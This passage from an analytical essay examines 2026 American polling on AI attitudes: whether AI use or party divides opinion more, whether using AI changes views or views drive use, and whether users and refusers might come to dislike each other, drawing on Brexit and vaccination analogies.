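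Opinion polarization would require both ends to grow. In Pew's surveys, the concerned group grew by 15 points between 2021 and 2026, while the excited group shrank by half. As a result, the chance that two randomly chosen Americans would include one who was more concerned and one who was more excited fell from 13% (2 × 0.37 × 0.18) to 9%. Pew changed the question's wording slightly after 2021, but the 2022 figures are so close to those of 2021 that this probably made little difference.

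A shift toward one side is different from both ambivalence and polarization. If attitudes kept shifting against AI, the United States could end up with a broad majority that disliked AI, used it anyway and felt no hostility toward other users. The national shift has mostly paused since 2023, but it has continued among young adults. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* shows their excitement falling as their worry rises. Young adults are also among the heaviest users, so if a disapproving majority of users forms, it will probably form among them first.

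### How ambivalence could end

Weakly held opinions can also be easy to organize. Converse found little constraint in the public's opinions overall, but people's answers to two questions about Black Americans, one on desegregating schools and the other on fair treatment in jobs and housing, had a correlation of 0.57. This was far higher than for any other pair of issues, and higher than the 0.31 for a similar pair among candidates for Congress. People already had feelings about the group involved, so they could connect the questions without a theory of government.

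Such a connection can spread quickly. In 1960 almost the whole American electorate learned that the Democratic candidate for president, John F. Kennedy, was Catholic, and Converse found that this affected the votes of even the least politically informed Protestants and Catholics. Opinions of AI could divide along group lines just as fast if people came to see AI as helping one familiar group at another's expense.

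The people who run AI companies could be such a group, but a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in them. A group that most people already distrust is more likely to unite the public against AI than to divide it. Cues from rival party leaders would be more divisive. They would probably also have more effect than in Converse's day, when the parties were so mixed that it was hard to predict someone's opinions from their party.

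There are already signs of a party division on some questions. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. The gap in YouGov's May poll was only 9 points, but the two polls used different panels, so the division may not have grown. The parties gave similar priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries, and the environment, at least, divided the parties long before chatbots.

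However, most people have not picked a party to follow on AI. In Labow's figures, 23% trust the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither to do a good job. A presidential campaign fought partly over AI could lead many of that 39% to take a side.

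## Whether use or party divides opinion more

If people split into camps over AI, they could divide by use or by party. The best way to compare the two is to break down the same survey answers by each, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center did in June and July 2026 with its panel of 1,320 adults. It classed 253 of them as non-users, who had not used AI in the past month, and 483 as heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day. Nearly all the rest were light users.

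Many non-users are not refusers, and some heavy users are presumably reluctant, so the gap between committed adopters and committed refusers is probably wider than any gap Annenberg found between levels of use.

### The Annenberg gaps

| | Non-users | Heavy users | Gap by use | Democrats | Republicans | Gap by party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expect a negative impact on the US | 54% | 29% | 25 points | 41% | 36% | 5 points |
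| Say government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 63% | 8 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 64% | 60% | 4 | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Expect harm to jobs | 58% | 57% | 1 | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Expect harm to education | 49% | 31% | 18 | 46% | 33% | 13 |
| Expect harm to the environment | 54% | 46% | 8 | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Expect harm to the accuracy of online news | 57% | 49% | 8 | 57% | 45% | 12 |
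| Expect harm to privacy | 68% | 69% | −1 | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Expect harm to children's safety online | 66% | 55% | 11 | 66% | 57% | 9 |

Some of these gaps are small enough to be chance. With a design effect of 1.67, the 253 non-users carry about as much information as 151 people from a simple random sample, and the 483 heavy users about as much as 289. The margin of error for the first gap by use is therefore:

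1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 151 + 0.29 × 0.71 / 289) = 0.095, or 9.5 points

The same calculation for the 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans gives a margin of 7.3 points. The margins in the other rows are similar, so chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap by use of at least 10 points or a gap by party of at least 8. These margins are rough, because weighting may reduce precision more in some groups than in others. Even if there were no real differences, about one of the 18 gaps in the table would exceed its margin by chance, so the 11-point gap on children's safety is the least certain of those that exceed their margins.

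By this test, party divides people on every question in the table except the broadest one, where use divides them by 25 points. Use also divides them on education and perhaps on children's safety. Non-users and heavy users look almost identical on jobs partly because 14% of non-users were unsure, compared with 5% of heavy users. Among people who gave an opinion, 67% of non-users and 60% of heavy users expected harm to jobs, a gap that is still within the margin.

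Heavy users seem to differ from non-users mainly in how much good they expect from AI. In two surveys in 2026, Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life. The share expecting a positive impact differed more by use than by party in ten of them, while the share expecting a negative impact differed more by party than by use in eight. In medical research, the most extreme case, 72% of heavy users and 31% of non-users expected AI to help, compared with 57% of both Democrats and Republicans. One possible reason is that people can see for themselves whether a chatbot is useful, but have to rely on the news and politicians to learn how AI affects jobs or the environment.

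Even among the heavy users, only 29% expected AI's impact on the country to be positive. Another 29% expected it to be negative, and 37% expected it to be equally both.

### How solid the use gap is

Comparing non-users with heavy users overstates how much use divides opinion, because it leaves out the light users in between. The party comparison leaves out only independents, a much smaller group. A fairer comparison is between heavy users and everyone else. About 45% of everyone else expected a negative impact, and the 16-point gap between them and heavy users is still about three times the party gap.

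The use gap was also much smaller in the spring. In February and March, 46% of non-users and 34% of heavy users expected a negative impact, a gap of 12 points with a margin of error of about 10. Light users were as negative as non-users. But nearly a quarter of non-users were unsure then, compared with 15% in the summer. Excluding people who were unsure, the gap was 24 points in the spring and 33 in the summer. Use is clearly associated with a less negative view of AI, but the size of the difference is hard to determine. The party gaps on regulation and data centers were steadier, at 24 and 18 points in the spring.

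The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that heavy users of AI are less negative about it than people who use it less, even after accounting for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. How much people had heard about AI made no difference once use was taken into account. These results don't show whether using AI improves people's opinion of it or whether people who already like AI use it more.

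### Why it matters that both parties use AI

In the summer survey, 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans had not used AI in the past month, while 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were heavy users. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* reports a poll with a similar result. In that poll, 26% of each party used AI regularly, while 30% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans had never used it.

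So the split between users and non-users cuts across party lines. Social scientists have long argued that divisions that cut across each other make conflict milder. In *Political Man* (1960), the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued that people with ties to opposing groups feel less strongly about politics. In *A Cross-Cutting Calm* (2016), the political scientist Lilliana Mason found that Americans whose party matched their other social identities reacted more emotionally to political threats than those whose identities conflicted.

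For AI, this means that a Democrat who uses ChatGPT every day will find about as many Republicans as Democrats among her fellow users. Her colleagues who refuse to use AI are no more likely than anyone else to be Republicans, so she has little reason to associate refusing AI with the other party.

Suppose instead that use and party coincided, so that half of Democrats did not use AI and half used it lightly, while half of Republicans used it lightly and half heavily. At the summer survey's rates, differences in use alone would lead 47% of Democrats and about 35% of Republicans to expect a negative impact. Adding the existing 5-point party gap would widen the difference to about 17 points, and the parties would be distinguishable by their AI use as well as their opinions.

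Bloom and Makridis found that Democrats are slightly more likely than Republicans to use AI at work. Democrats are also more critical of AI, whereas heavy users in general are less critical, so this difference makes the party divide match the divide between users and non-users even less. For the two divides to match, many Democrats would have to stop using AI.

### The 99-point gap

The public relations firm 5W reports a much larger figure in *Daily AI users are +57. Everyone else is −42*. Net favorability of AI, the share with a favorable view minus the share with an unfavorable one, was +57 among daily users and −42 among people who rarely or never use AI. That is a gap of 99 points, compared with about 14 between the parties. The headline's "everyone else" is wrong, since people who use AI occasionally belong to neither group.

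5W attributes these numbers to a February 2026 poll of 1,228 people by Data for Progress (2026), a progressive polling group. That poll presumably surveyed likely voters through web panels, as the group's March poll did.

The 99-point gap is so large partly because it compares net scores, which subtract the unfavorable share from the favorable share. Someone who switches from an unfavorable view to a favorable one therefore counts twice. The gaps in the two shares average 49.5 points for the 99-point net gap, and 7 points for the 14-point net gap between parties.

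Annenberg's question about AI's impact on the country can be scored the same way.

| | Net gap by use | Net gap by party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data for Progress, as reported by 5W | 99 points | About 14 points |
| Annenberg, summer 2026 | 45 points | 12 points |

The two polls found nearly the same gap in opinion between parties but very different gaps by AI use. Annenberg offered a middle answer, that the impact would be equally positive and negative, which 35% chose, and it counted some people who use AI less than daily as heavy users. Both differences would shrink its use gap. But the middle answer should have shrunk the party gap too, so something else may have widened the use gap in the Data for Progress poll.

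Careless respondents could make use appear to divide opinion more than it does. People sometimes rush through opt-in surveys for the reward and agree with whatever comes up. Suppose that 15% of a sample really use AI daily, and that 60% of them view it favorably and 40% unfavorably, for a net score of +20. Another 5% of the sample carelessly claim to use AI daily and to like it. Favorability among apparent daily users rises to 70%, and their net score doubles to +40. If the careless respondents were spread evenly between the parties, the party gap would hardly change.

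Some pollsters check for false reports of AI use. For Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), Ipsos included a made-up AI service in the list of services people might have used, and removed anyone who selected it.

Other opt-in polls show a wide gap by use. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found in October that 56% of Americans used AI weekly, and that among the 45% who viewed it unfavorably, 35% did. That means about 28% of weekly users had an unfavorable view, compared with about 66% of everyone else. This 38-point difference is well below the 49.5 points in the Data for Progress poll.

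A Morning Consult poll is harder to reconcile with Annenberg's. Morning Consult conducted it for the Washington AI Network, a forum whose annual gala has sponsors including Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft. The network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that the 18% of adults who use AI several times a day differed from adults overall by 20 to 40 points on most questions. Two-thirds of them would support a local data center, compared with 34% of all adults. In Annenberg's survey, only 17% of heavy users supported one.

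Different definitions of heavy use can't explain the gap between the two polls. Heavy users who supported a local data center made up about 12% of all adults in Morning Consult's poll (two-thirds of the 18% who were heavy users), but only about 6% in Annenberg's (17% of the 34%), even though Annenberg defined heavy use more broadly. The gap could come from differences in the samples, but also from Annenberg letting people say they neither supported nor opposed data centers, or from data centers becoming less popular over the year.

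Heavy AI users in Morning Consult's survey were also more likely than other people to say that they always check AI's answers, and more likely to say that they had acted on an answer that week without checking it. These could both be true because heavy users ask AI more questions, but people who agree with every survey statement would also answer this way.

The Washington AI Network concludes that heavy use, rather than party or age, divides the country. Its poll may support this for trust in AI, but Annenberg's results contradict it for jobs, regulation and data centers.

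### How far the parties disagree on policy

The party gap on data centers appears in other polls too. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 63% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans opposed building a data center in their community. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low* cites a Politico poll in which 53% of 2024 Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed one within three miles of their home. The parties also differ on job worries. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans feared losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The gap by use was smaller, at about 46% of employed non-users and 42% of employed heavy users.

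The size of the party gap on regulation depends on the question asked. In a July 2026 opt-in survey of 5,154 adults, reported in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated, a gap of 5 points compared with 22 in Annenberg's survey. Cousens, Smith and Russell (2025), in *Views of AI and data centers*, found a gap of 4 points (63% and 59%) when they asked whether there should be more regulation.

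Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, which is partly a question about the Trump administration. A Republican who wants strict rules may still be reluctant to say her own party has failed to provide them. On a similar question, Gottfried and colleagues found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The parties may therefore disagree more about who is in charge than about what the rules should be. But both Rutgers and Cousens and colleagues used opt-in samples, where careless answers unrelated to people's politics could also hide a real party gap.

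Rutgers also found that 48% of daily users and 50% of all adults were worried about AI. This fits Annenberg's finding that heavy users expect more benefits from AI than non-users do but share many of their fears.

### Age, gender and education

Age divides opinion about as much as party does, and on some questions more. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of adults under 30 and 30% of those aged 65 and over expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, a gap of 17 points with a margin of error of about 11. On harm to the environment, the gap was 32 points (67% and 35%), wider than any gap by use or party in the table. The younger group was more negative on both questions even though it had fewer non-users (15%, compared with 34% of the oldest group).

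Navigator's opt-in polls suggest the opposite about age. Boudreau found that people under 55 were more favorable to AI than older people (47% vs. 36%). Her question was about AI in general rather than its future impact, and her younger group included people well into middle age, so both results could be right. But careless respondents in opt-in polls often claim to be young, as the false poll result about young Americans and the Holocaust suggests. Annenberg's result is therefore safer to rely on, especially as Gottfried and colleagues also found young adults the most negative.

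Men are more positive about AI than women. In Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026), 29% of men and 17% of women expected AI to benefit them personally. Different rates of use are unlikely to be the main reason, since Pew Research Center (2026) found that 44% of both men and women use ChatGPT, although men were more likely to use several other chatbots. Among people under 55, Boudreau found that 58% of men and 36% of women viewed AI favorably, a gap twice as large as the one between Trump and Harris voters (50% and 39%). The University of Michigan's *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 742 people in which nonbinary and transgender participants were the most negative, while Black participants were more positive than white ones.

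The party gap in attitudes toward AI would probably be wider if Democrats and Republicans had the same levels of education. In a Fox News poll, voters with a college degree were at least 10 points more likely than those without one to call AI a good thing, whether for society, their daily lives or their careers. Bloom and Makridis found that 57% of the Democrats in their panel of workers had a college degree, compared with 30% of the Republicans. Democrats are more critical of AI even though they are more likely to have a degree.

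## Whether using AI changes attitudes or attitudes decide who uses it

Heavy users of AI are less negative about it than non-users, and the forecasts depend on why. If using AI makes people like it more, many people who start using it will become less negative about it, and fewer people will refuse it as use spreads. If people use AI because they already liked it, starting to use it won't change anyone's mind, and the gap between users and non-users could last for decades.

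A survey taken once can't show whether using AI changes people's attitudes or their attitudes decide whether they use it. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, and his team found that frequent users of AI trust it more and worry about it less. When Gault (2026) asked him about this link for *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, he said, "We do not know which direction that relationship runs."

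### Four explanations for the gap

The simplest explanation is that experience with AI changes people's opinions of it. For example, someone tries a chatbot for a cover letter, finds that it helps, and thinks better of AI in general. Another explanation is self-selection, meaning that people who already think well of AI try it and people who despise it don't.

A third factor could also influence both whether someone uses AI and what they think of it. Someone optimistic about technology in general will be quicker to try AI and to approve of it, without either causing the other. Occupation could work the same way, since a programmer has more uses for a chatbot than a bus driver does and probably hears more praise for it from colleagues.

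There is some evidence that a general liking of technology may partly explain why people who use AI view it more favorably. BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* describes a Gallup survey that asked whether AI was just the latest in a long line of useful advances or a threat to humans and society. Among daily users of generative AI, 71% called it just another advance, compared with 35% of people who never used it. The survey also found a 27-point gap between regular users and non-users of voice assistants such as Alexa, and a gap of about 20 points for smart home devices. Using Alexa to check the weather can't teach people much about AI's effect on humanity. Some users of these devices presumably used chatbots too, which would account for part of the gap.

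Annenberg found that heavy users were less negative about AI even after accounting for party, age, education and several other traits, but it did not account for occupation or optimism about technology.

The last explanation is that people justify their choices after making them. In a 1959 experiment, the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do very dull tasks, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next student that the tasks were enjoyable. Students who got $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who got $20. Festinger argued that $20 was reason enough to lie, while the students who got $1 had to persuade themselves that they had more or less told the truth. People who use AI despite misgivings might drop those misgivings for the same reason. People who refuse AI can also justify their choice this way, since anyone who has turned down a useful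 tool has a motive to think badly of it.

Each explanation predicts something different about people who start using AI.

| Explanation | Their views before starting | Their views after starting | If researchers give people AI at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experience | Like other non-users' | Improve if AI proves useful | Views improve |
| Self-selection | Already more favorable | Stay the same | Views stay the same |
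| Third factor | Already more favorable, because of their job or outlook | Stay the same | Views stay the same |
| Justification | Like other non-users' | Improve even if AI disappoints | Views change little, since people didn't choose to use it |

More than one of these could be true at once.

### What happened to opinion as use spread

In Annenberg's summer survey, heavy users of AI were 25 points less likely than non-users to expect it to have a negative impact on the country. Pew's figure for chatbot use rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026. If using AI caused the whole 25-point difference, that rise should have reduced the share of people expecting a negative impact by about 4 points (0.16 × 25).

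Pew's measure of concern instead went from 51% to 52%. The latest figure has a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). If the 2024 survey was about as precise, the margin for the change is about 2.5 points, so sampling error is unlikely to have hidden a 4-point fall.

This calculation is rough because it mixes two survey questions. A person can be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life without expecting it to harm the country. The calculation also treats every new user as a heavy user. Annenberg's figures imply that light users were only about 13 points less negative than non-users in the summer. If starting to use AI causes that difference, the expected fall is about 2 points, which Pew's surveys could easily miss.

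Bad news that reached everyone could also hide a real effect of use. If stories about layoffs and rogue AI agents raised concern by 5 points, and wider use lowered it by 4, Pew would still have found the 1-point rise it reported.

Opinion worsened much more in the Quinnipiac University Poll, which measured both use and opinion. The share of Americans who had never used AI tools fell from 33% in April 2025 to 27% in March 2026. Even if use had the full 25-point effect, that drop would cut negativity by only 1.5 points. But the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% to 55%. Some of the rise came from people who had previously had no opinion. Among those who gave an opinion, the negative share still rose from 54% to 62%, so something else outweighed any improvement from use.

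Trust in AI's answers is a fairer test of whether using AI changes attitudes, because users can check an answer but can't check what AI will do to the job market. The share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% over the same period, but the share who trusted its information most or almost all of the time was largely unchanged, at 21% in 2026.

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that attitudes across 32 countries have also changed little since a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT arrived.

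If self-selection alone explains why users and non-users differ, wider use should not change national opinion. Yet users and non-users can both become more negative as groups without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 30 people out of 100 use AI, and 6 of them are negative about it. Another 20 people, 8 of them negative, are about to start. The other 50, of whom 30 are negative, never will. When the 20 start, the negative share rises from 20% to 28% among users and from 54% to 60% among non-users, while the overall share stays at 44%.

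| | Negative among users | Negative among non-users | Negative overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the 20 start | 20% | 54% | 44% |
| After the 20 start | 28% | 60% | 44% |

The 20 newcomers were friendlier to AI than the other non-users but less friendly than the people already using it, so their switch makes both groups less friendly on average. A pollster who saw the negative share of non-users rise from 54% to 60% might conclude that refusers were becoming more hostile, when the least hostile non-users had become users.

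### Panels and experiments

Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, can show what happens to people's views after they start using AI. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) describes long-term evidence on the psychological impact of conversational AI as scarce. Its own panel had 114 adults who had taken part in an experiment in 2024 and answered another survey in August 2025.

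In the five-week experiment described in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), 89 people used an assigned chatbot for at least 10 minutes a day, for purposes such as managing stress and talking through personal struggles. Another 60 used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to their chatbots, but people can be attached to a chatbot without approving of AI in society.

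Suh and colleagues asked about general attitudes toward AI in the follow-up survey, but they were mainly interested in problematic use, meaning use that people find hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their lives. People who were more strongly motivated to use AI in 2024 reported more problematic use a year later, especially if they used it to manage their feelings. That result doesn't show whether using AI changed anyone's opinion of it.

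Comparing the two groups' attitudes might not help much, because only 69 people in one group and 45 in the other answered the follow-up. With so few people, the margin of error is nearly 0.4 standard deviations, large enough to hide a moderate effect. All the participants had also volunteered for a study of AI use, which committed refusers would be unlikely to do.

Randomly choosing who gets AI is a better way to isolate its effect. In a 2023 working paper, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 college-educated professionals two writing tasks and had a randomly chosen half sign up for ChatGPT between them. Those who got ChatGPT worked faster and wrote better. They also became both more excited and more concerned about automation than the others. These were first impressions of a new product, and months of use might have a different effect. Still, the result suggests that a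 better chatbot won't necessarily make people view AI more favorably.

Neither experiment gave AI to people who had refused it and then measured their attitudes toward regulation or data centers months later. Such a study would be the most useful one for the forecasts, and without it nobody can reliably estimate how much using AI would change refusers' minds.

The evidence that attitudes affect use is somewhat stronger. In Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues' grading task, people who had moralized AI more in an earlier survey used it less. Using AI on the task can't have caused an attitude they already held, although earlier experience with AI might have.

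Self-selection may weaken as AI becomes more useful. *Augmenting Coaching with GenAI* (2025) found that coaches with negative attitudes to AI used it less, but only if they thought it was having little impact. Among coaches who saw a large impact, attitudes were not significantly related to use. These findings are correlational, so use may have shaped attitudes rather than the reverse. If the pattern holds more widely, though, many people who dislike AI will use it, and the gap in attitudes between users and non-users could narrow even if nobody comes to like AI more.

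### Learning about AI

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel used data from several countries and six further studies to show that people who knew less about how AI works were typically more open to using it. These people were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did things that seemed to require a human mind. Their openness didn't come from thinking AI was more capable or more ethical. If awe explains it, teaching people how chatbots work could make them less keen, although companies and schools sometimes hope for the opposite. The main finding is a correlation, however, and doesn't show how much a course would change anyone's mind.

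Self-reported knowledge of AI has a different relationship with people's views than tested knowledge does. In the March Quinnipiac University poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But the first group was also more likely to be at least somewhat excited (44% against 12%). This seems to conflict with Tully, Longoni and Appel, unless many people who claim to know a great deal about AI would do badly on a test of it.

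Frequent users of AI can be more positive about some of its effects and more negative about others. Gallup (2025) found that people who had used five or six AI-enabled products in the past week were more positive than lighter users about AI's effect on medical diagnosis and treatment, but more negative about its effect on the spread of misinformation.

### Worried countries and less worried users

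Daily AI use and worry about AI are both higher in a group of seven wealthy Western countries than elsewhere, which seems at first to show that using AI makes people worry. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports the first results of a survey that Gallup is conducting with Microsoft, covering 37 countries so far. *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* (Antipov, 2026) gives the detailed figures. An average of 29% of people in the seven countries use AI every day, compared with 17% in the other 30. The seven also have the highest levels of worry among adults who know about AI, from 57% in Malta to 74% in the United States. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

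Within those countries, however, the people who use AI most tend to worry less.

| Worried about AI | Daily users | Less frequent users | Never used AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 68% | 80% | 74% |
| Canada | 54% | 72% | 69% |

Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people per country, so the margin of error on each comparison is probably about 7 points. The difference between American daily users and people who have never used AI could therefore be chance, but the difference between daily and less frequent users probably isn't. In both countries, occasional users worry at least as much as people who have never tried AI, which we wouldn't expect if experience steadily reassured people. Reassurance may take a lot of use, or people who find AI worrying may try it and not make a habit of it.

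A pattern across countries can differ from the pattern within them because countries differ in many other ways. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic example in 1950, using the 1930 US census. States with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the US, because immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was already high. Similarly, something other than AI use could make both users and non-users in wealthy Western countries more worried.

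Results from Singapore suggest that heavy use does not cause pessimism about AI. Singapore has the highest daily use in the survey, at 46%, yet Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) reports that 77% of people there who know about AI expect it to help their country, compared with 36% in the United States. Trust in government may partly explain the difference. Stanford's annual AI report, cited in The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap*, shows that 81% of people in Singapore trust their government to regulate AI, compared with 31% of Americans, the lowest share of any country surveyed.

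Lippert reports that Pew's 37-country survey also found concern to be especially widespread in high-income countries. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) adds that people who are more aware of AI are more concerned about its effect on jobs. In many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because poorer and less educated people were more often unsure. So some of the difference between rich and poor countries could come from how many people have heard enough about AI to have an opinion.

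Expecting job losses doesn't always make people mainly concerned about AI, either. South Korea tied with Australia for the highest share expecting fewer jobs, at 76%. But Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, based on an earlier survey of 25 countries in 2025, found that only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited. In that survey, too, the pattern among individuals differed from the pattern among countries. According to Pew's *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025), concern tends to outweigh excitement more often among people who spend less time online, but richer, better-connected countries tend to be the most concerned.

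### Rising concern among young adults

The American trend by age is harder to reconcile with the idea that using AI changes attitudes. The Pew Research Center figures below show the share of each age group that is more concerned than excited about AI.

| Age | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 | Change since 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 31% | 39% | 55% | +16 points |
| 30–49 | 34% | 47% | 51% | +4 points |
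| 50–64 | 41% | 56% | 47% | −9 points |
| 65 and over | 43% | 59% | 59% | 0 points |

Concern has risen most among the people who use AI most, while a fall in concern among those aged 50 to 64 has helped keep the national figure flat. Other surveys also show young adults becoming more negative about AI. Gallup found that the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, while familiarity with AI increased in every age group. The Next Web reports that the share of Gen Z excited about AI fell from 36% to 22% in one year.

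Worry about jobs is a likely reason. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it rose only from 69% to 72%. The Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski, quoted by The Next Web, attributes young people's anger to worsening prospects for entry-level workers, and notes that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest.

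Young people may be becoming more negative about AI even though they use it, and for reasons that have little to do with how well it works. Gallup found that daily users were far less likely to be angry about AI than non-users of the same generation. This could mean that using AI makes people less angry about it, or that the angriest people avoid it.

*Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a study of computing students, found that college and university students who used generative AI more were generally more positive about it. But as a group, college and university students reported changing their views more often, and in a more critical direction, than high school students, whose attitudes were more stable and increasingly positive. This may be because students worry more about the job market as they get closer to entering it.

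## Whether users and refusers dislike each other

Someone can think her brother is wrong to use ChatGPT for everything and still want him at dinner. Users and refusers would be opposing camps only if disagreeing about AI changed how they treated each other. Researchers can find that out only by asking users and refusers about each other.

Most research on this kind of dislike, known as affective polarization, concerns political parties. Shoai (2025), in *Intergroup Hostility in the Public Sphere*, reviewed 458 studies of it and found that nearly a third looked at other divisions, such as those based on religion, territory or a shared opinion.

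### How researchers measure dislike

The most common tool for measuring dislike between groups is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate how warmly they feel toward a group, usually from 0 to 100. Someone who gives her own party 80 and the other party 30 has a "warmth bias" of 50. But Campos and Federico (2025), in *A New Measure of Affective Polarization*, warn that people who rate a party may be thinking of its leaders. They cite an experiment in which people felt warmer toward the other party's voters than toward the party itself or its politicians. A thermometer for "supporters of AI" would have the same problem, since people might be thinking of technology executives rather than a cousin who uses ChatGPT.

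Researchers can also have people rate how honest or selfish each side is, or say whether they would be happy with a friend, colleague or in-law from the other side. In choice experiments, people pick between imaginary candidates for a job or a spare room, and the researchers randomly vary which side each candidate is on. More simply, researchers can ask whether people think of themselves as belonging to a side at all.

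Campos and Federico developed nine questions to measure three parts of affective polarization: believing that the two sides are fundamentally different, disliking and avoiding the other side, and seeing one's own side as a matter of fundamental values. The three are related, but a person can have one without the others. Some refusers already treat AI as a moral matter, but they may not avoid people who use it.

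### Leavers and Remainers

Brexit is the best-documented case of an opinion turning into an identity outside party politics. In 2015, a year before the referendum, fewer than one in ten British people named the European Union as one of the two most important issues facing the country. The names "Remain" and "Leave" were also new. Voters were going to answer "Yes" or "No" until the Electoral Commission decided in September 2015 to make the question clearer.

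Hobolt and colleagues compared Brexit identities with party identities. By September 2017, 75% of people thought of themselves as a Leaver or a Remainer, about the same as the 74% who identified with a political party.

| September 2017 | Conservatives | Labour supporters | Leavers | Remainers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the public | 27% | 31% | 37% | 38% |
| Happy for their child to marry someone from the other side | 24% | 19% | 45% | 30% |
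| Happy to talk politics with the other side | 43% | 46% | 56% | 58% |

Party supporters were somewhat more hostile to each other on these questions, but hostility between Leavers and Remainers had reached most of that level in little more than a year. On a five-point scale, Remainers gave Leavers an average of 2.4 for good traits such as honesty and 3.6 for bad ones such as selfishness. They gave their own side 3.9 and 1.9.

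The choice experiments are more convincing, because people don't have to admit to any prejudice. Hobolt and colleagues showed about 1,600 people pairs of imaginary lodgers who differed in age, sex, hobbies, work, political party and Brexit vote. Both Leavers and Remainers preferred lodgers who had voted the same way they had, and the Brexit vote mattered more than party. A lodger's Brexit vote has very little to do with whether they will pay the rent or wash up, so this preference looks like a reaction to the group.

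Brexit identities also affected how people saw the economy. Leavers rated its performance in 2017 almost three-quarters of a point higher than Remainers did on a five-point scale, even after the researchers accounted for party.

The researchers doubt that most issues could produce all this. Referendums are common, but few leave lasting divisions. They suspect Brexit left them partly because it cut across the parties. AI use cuts across the American parties too, but nobody has had to vote for or against it.

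### Vaccinated and unvaccinated people

COVID-19 vaccination is a closer match to AI because the two sides differed in what they did and one was much larger. *COVID-vaccinated disdain unvaccinated, multi-country surveys find*, an article from the University of Minnesota health news service CIDRAP, describes three studies by Bor, Jørgensen and Petersen (2023) with 15,233 participants in total.

In the first study, 10,740 people in 21 countries judged imaginary people whose characteristics varied at random. Vaccinated participants were 13 percentage points more unhappy about a close relative marrying an unvaccinated person than a vaccinated one. The figure for an immigrant from the Middle East was 5 points. Unvaccinated participants favored their own side by only 2 points.

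The second study, in six countries, measured how much people liked or disliked each other. Vaccinated people disliked the unvaccinated by 14 points more than they disliked other vaccinated people, about the same as the difference for drug addicts (15 points). Unvaccinated people disliked the vaccinated by only 1 point more than they disliked each other, which could be chance. Dislike was strongest among people who had no contact with the group they disliked. That is mildly encouraging for AI, because most refusers must have friends or relatives who use it.

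Fear of infection explains only part of this hostility. In the third study, vaccinated Americans were 28 points less likely to respect an unvaccinated person's freedom of movement, and restricting movement might have slowed the virus. But they were also 7 points less likely to respect that person's freedom to express political views on social media, which carries no risk of infection.

The political scientist Sebastian Jungkunz found a similar imbalance in Germany, and found that it depended on identity (*Asymmetric polarization by vaccination status identification during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2024). In December 2021, Jungkunz asked 6,100 people how likeable they found an imaginary person who was vaccinated or did not want to be, on a scale from −50 to +50. Vaccinated people rated those who refused the vaccine −16 on average, while unvaccinated people rated the vaccinated −6. For comparison,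 voters for mainstream parties rated supporters of the far-right AfD −26.

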